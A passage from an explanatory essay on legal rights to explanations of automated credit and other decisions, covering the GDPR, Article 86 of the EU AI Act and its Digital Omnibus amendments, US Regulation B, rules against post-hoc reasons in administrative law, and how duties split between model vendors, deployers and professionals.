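D&B's secrecy argument raised the question of who decides what a company may withhold. Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion because the competing interests must be weighed case by case.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data now has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the information, but secrecy should not be a reason to tell them nothing.

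Suppose the bank in the loan example claimed that its weights of 4, 3 and −6 were secret. A judge could read the formula and redo the sum, then order the bank to tell the applicant which three entries it used and that the loan would have been approved without the two missed payments. The weights would stay confidential, and the applicant would get a short explanation that the judge had checked against the calculation.

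This is the best answer in these rules to the problem that recipients can't verify what they read, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment and the ruling by the Court of Justice, which the Vienna court then still had to apply. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. A judge who has to check a neural network rather than three multiplications will also need an expert.

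### When a person confirms the score

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank might try to avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm". The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives the score, such as a lender, draws strongly on it.

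That reasoning explains why the duty could fall on D&B, even though the phone company sent the refusal. But D&B may not know what score the phone company required for a €10 contract, or why. A full explanation would require D&B to account for the score and the phone company to account for its cut-off.

If a clerk really assesses the file himself and only takes the score into account, the decision may fall outside the GDPR right. A newer right in the EU's AI Act could help the applicant in this case.

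### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, in RGPD's copy of the Act, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer, so she doesn't have to find out who built the system. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if:

- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits
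- the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights

The duty to explain applies even when a decision is only partly automated. A bank that adds a clerk to the process would therefore still have to explain what the system contributed. If the clerk only confirmed the system's refusal, a letter presenting the refusal as his own assessment would misstate the system's role.

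Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the exceptions to the right to an explanation under Article 86. The right doesn't cover decisions based on safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or water and electricity supply. EU or national law may restrict it further, and it doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. Many medical systems also fall outside Article 86 because they count as high-risk under product-safety law rather than Annex III. A patient whose diagnosis depends on such a system would have to rely on other rules.

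Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations". It doesn't include the word "actually" or any equivalent, but it would be odd for a court to call a false explanation meaningful, particularly after the judgment in CK's case. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must be able to use these explanations to challenge decisions effectively. A more sceptical piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

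### Did the Omnibus postpone it?

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, does not postpone Article 86. The Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus amends no article between 77 and 95.

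The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, was postponed. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody yet has a right that depends on this classification. An applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. The text supports both readings, and a court will have to choose between them if someone brings a case before December 2027.

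Even if the applicant is right, the duties that would support her claim start later. Developers must give deployers instructions for use, and deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but both duties are in the postponed sections. For 16 months, a bank could owe her an explanation while the software company did not yet have to supply the information needed to write it.

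As amended, the Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that "operator" includes deployers. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model of system. A bank that kept an old scoring model with the same design could therefore argue that it will never owe explanations under Article 86. That argument could fail if regular retraining counts as a significant change in design, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether it does. The exemption is temporary for systems meant for public authorities, whose developers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030.

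None of this affects the right that CK used. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), those were still under negotiation.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

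The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender must take the reasons from that system and may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose a factor even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repayment. So if an American bank refused someone mainly because she filled in the form at three in the morning, it would have to tell her so, and could not cite her income instead because that sounded more reasonable.

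The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she scores in a middle band and a clerk refuses her after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from his review. A clerk who confirms a low score and then looks through the file for a better-sounding ground would break this rule, even if everything he wrote about the applicant was true.

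Regulation B still protects people better against false reasons than against unhelpful ones, because the explanation it requires can contain very little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, or why it matters. It can also choose between comparison groups, which may change the reason that comes first.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two documents on how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) concluded that lenders may not base credit decisions on a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The second document (CFPB, 2023) concluded that lenders may not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if those reasons do not accurately identify the real ones.

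The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders can no longer cite them as the bureau's current position, but the withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. Separately, under the commentary on the sample forms, lenders should not tick the closest available reason if it isn't the one they used. A bank whose language model recommends refusals for unknown reasons therefore has much the same legal problem as before, though it may face less pressure from the bureau.

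Colorado tried to extend similar duties beyond credit. Its 2024 AI law, as enacted, required deployers to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance, and to explain how much the system had contributed. Deployers also had to let people correct wrong data and appeal, and developers had to supply deployers with documentation. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 so that it could revise it in the 2026 session. The 2024 text is therefore a useful example of how to divide duties, but not a guide to what Colorado currently requires of deployers.

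### Why courts reject reasons invented later

American administrative law goes further by fixing when a public agency must have its reasons. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in SEC v. Chenery. The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission claimed to be applying principles that courts had already established.

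The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The Commission then defended its order by appealing to its own experience with reorganisations. This might have been a good reason, but the Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it when it acted.

One justification is that Congress gave the decision to the Commission, so a judge who accepted a new ground from its lawyers would be letting someone else decide. Another is that people can't effectively challenge an agency that replaces each reason they defeat. Officials who know that only their original grounds will count are also more likely to think about those grounds before they act.

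The rule doesn't stop an agency from reaching the same result. After losing, the Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same conclusion based on its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. In 2020, when the Court reviewed the attempt to end a programme protecting people who had entered the United States as children, it said the agency had the same choice. The agency could explain its original reasons more fully, or make a new decision with new reasons by following the required procedures.

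### Does this apply to a deployer?

The argument about authority doesn't apply to a private bank. Congress has not delegated the loan decision to it, and courts don't generally review loans to see whether the bank reasoned well. So a court could not order the bank to reconsider just by citing Chenery.

The practical arguments apply much better. An applicant who proves that her income is high should not then hear that the real problem was her address. Employment law has a comparable rule for private organisations. In McKennon v. Nashville Banner (1995), a newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old woman, who sued for age discrimination. During the case, the newspaper learned that she had copied confidential documents, and argued that it would have dismissed her for that anyway. The Supreme Court held that this could not defeat her claim, because the newspaper could not have acted on something it didn't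 know. The copying could still limit what she recovered.

A deployer can apply the distinction between re-explaining a decision and deciding again. If the bank refused the applicant because of her recent move and now thinks her income is too low, it can reassess her application and refuse it for that reason. It should date the second decision and admit that the first had a different basis, rather than send her the new reason as an explanation of the old refusal.

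This wouldn't forbid post-hoc explanations, which can still report the original reason for the decision. To produce one, the bank needs to keep the file and the version of the model it used.

### A false reason given on time

An official can also record a false reason when making a decision, and comparing that reason with later statements won't show that it is false. The Supreme Court faced this problem in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said he did so because the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

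The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Department of Justice asked for it, and that his own staff had looked for a department that would make the request. The Court accepted that a secretary could reasonably choose to ask about citizenship, but rejected Ross's voting-rights explanation because it seemed "contrived", and sent the matter back. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts review reasons to obtain genuine justifications, and that accepting invented ones would defeat that purpose.

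The census case is a warning about automatic letters. Software can produce a refusal and a paragraph about income at the same time, so the bank can truthfully say that it gave its reason when it made the decision. If the paragraph has no connection to the score, it is as contrived as the voting-rights story, though perhaps nobody intended to deceive. Emails and a timeline revealed the mismatch in the census case. Someone could check the bank's reason by changing the income in the file and running the model again.

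The Court treated the census case as unusual, and judges don't normally reject a stated reason just because an official also had others. A bank's letter likewise needn't list every influence, as long as the ones it lists were real.

### A technical standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. Two of them concern honesty. One of these, "explanation accuracy", requires an explanation to correctly reflect why or how the system produced its output, which is close to faithfulness. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the output itself.

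The other principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. A credit model trained on people with long credit histories should therefore flag a newly arrived immigrant's application instead of scoring it as usual. Companies don't have to follow either principle, but a bank could write both into its contract with a supplier.

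### Developer, deployer and professional

The main rules give quite different answers about who owes what, but they mostly look to the organisation closest to the decision.

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | To whom | What it has to cover | Must it give the real ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision, such as D&B | The person assessed | The procedure and principles, and which of her data were used | Yes |
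| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, though the wording doesn't spell this out |
| Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | The specific, principal reasons | Yes |
| US administrative law | The agency | The people affected, and a reviewing court | The grounds for the agency's action | Yes, and the agency must have relied on them at the time |

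None of them requires a company to explain itself to a loan applicant merely because it built the model. This is reasonable because the applicant dealt with the bank, and the bank can change its decision. But the bank may not know why the model gave the applicant that score, so a workable division of duties has to include the developer.

The developer should answer for what only it can know: what data it trained the model on, what it designed the model to predict, how its explanation method works, and where that method fails. The deployer should answer for which system it chose, where it set the cut-off, whether what it sends people is true, and whether it corrects mistakes. It can't shift these responsibilities to the vendor. Lenders that use a third party's model still have to comply with the credit laws, according to a JD Supra commentary on the 2022 circular.

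One company can have both sets of duties. Under the AI Act's definitions, a bank that commissions a model and puts it into service under its own name is both the deployer and the "provider", the Act's word for the developer, so it cannot claim that the provider's duties belong to a vendor.

A professional who passes on an explanation has a narrower duty, but a personal one. In 2023 a federal judge fined New York lawyers $5,000 after their brief cited invented cases. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers have to check what they file. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers needn't become AI experts but should understand the limits of the tools they use, and that how much they have to check depends on the tool and the task.

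The same approach works for a doctor. Suppose a system recommends a biopsy and lists an irregular border on the scan as its main reason. If the doctor sees the irregular border herself, she can tell the patient that it justifies a biopsy. She can't vouch that it led to the system's recommendation, because she has only checked the scan. She could keep her own reason separate from the system's by saying, "The software flagged this scan, and I can see an irregular border here that worries me."

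A clerk who has neither the time nor the authority to check the reasons he gives should not have the same duty. If his employer gives him a reason on a screen and expects him to repeat it to forty people a day, the employer is responsible for whether it is true. The clerk should still speak up if he has grounds to think it is false.

### When the deployer can't check the vendor

This division fails if the deployer can't verify the developer's account. Suppose the bank rents a scoring service that returns a score and a code for the main reason. The bank takes 100 refused files with the code for "length of residence", changes that entry to ten years in each, and runs them again. The score stays the same in 20 files, where the code looks wrong. It rises in the other 80, so length of residence made a difference there, but the bank still doesn't know whether it was the main reason. To find out,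 the bank would have to test the other entries too, and know which comparison group the developer uses.

Even this limited test requires the vendor's cooperation. A contract may forbid test queries, or the vendor may update the model every week, so that the version that refused the applicant no longer exists. The bank would then be passing on a reason it could not check. If the reason was false, it would mislead the applicant even though no one at the bank had lied.

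Her legal position may depend on how the two companies divide the work. If the vendor calculates the scores itself, as D&B did, a European applicant may be able to demand an explanation from it directly. If the vendor sells software that the bank runs on its own computers, she has to ask the bank. A data protection authority can demand information from the organisation that controls the data and from any company that processes the data on its behalf, but a vendor that only sold the software may be neither. The AI Act, as amended, partly fills this gap by letting bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through a market surveillance authority, which can request it from the developer. However, much of that documentation is required only by the postponed duties.

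American courts have disagreed about how much secrecy is compatible with a fair procedure. In State v. Loomis (2016), a man sentenced to six years in prison objected that he could not examine how COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had calculated his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores if they had other grounds for the sentence and received a written warning about the tool's limits, including its secrecy. Although accurate, the warning did not help him check his score.

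A federal court in Texas was less accommodating in 2017. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's secret algorithm to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers could not reproduce their scores, and the district did not check them. The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district later settled. He wrote that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the company keep its trade secrets.

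His ruling was based on constitutional duties that a private bank doesn't have, but the bank can make the same choice. Before signing a contract, it can insist on the right to run test files, access to old versions of the model, and an independent auditor who can inspect the explanation method in confidence. If the vendor refuses, the bank can buy another system or have its staff assess applications without the score.
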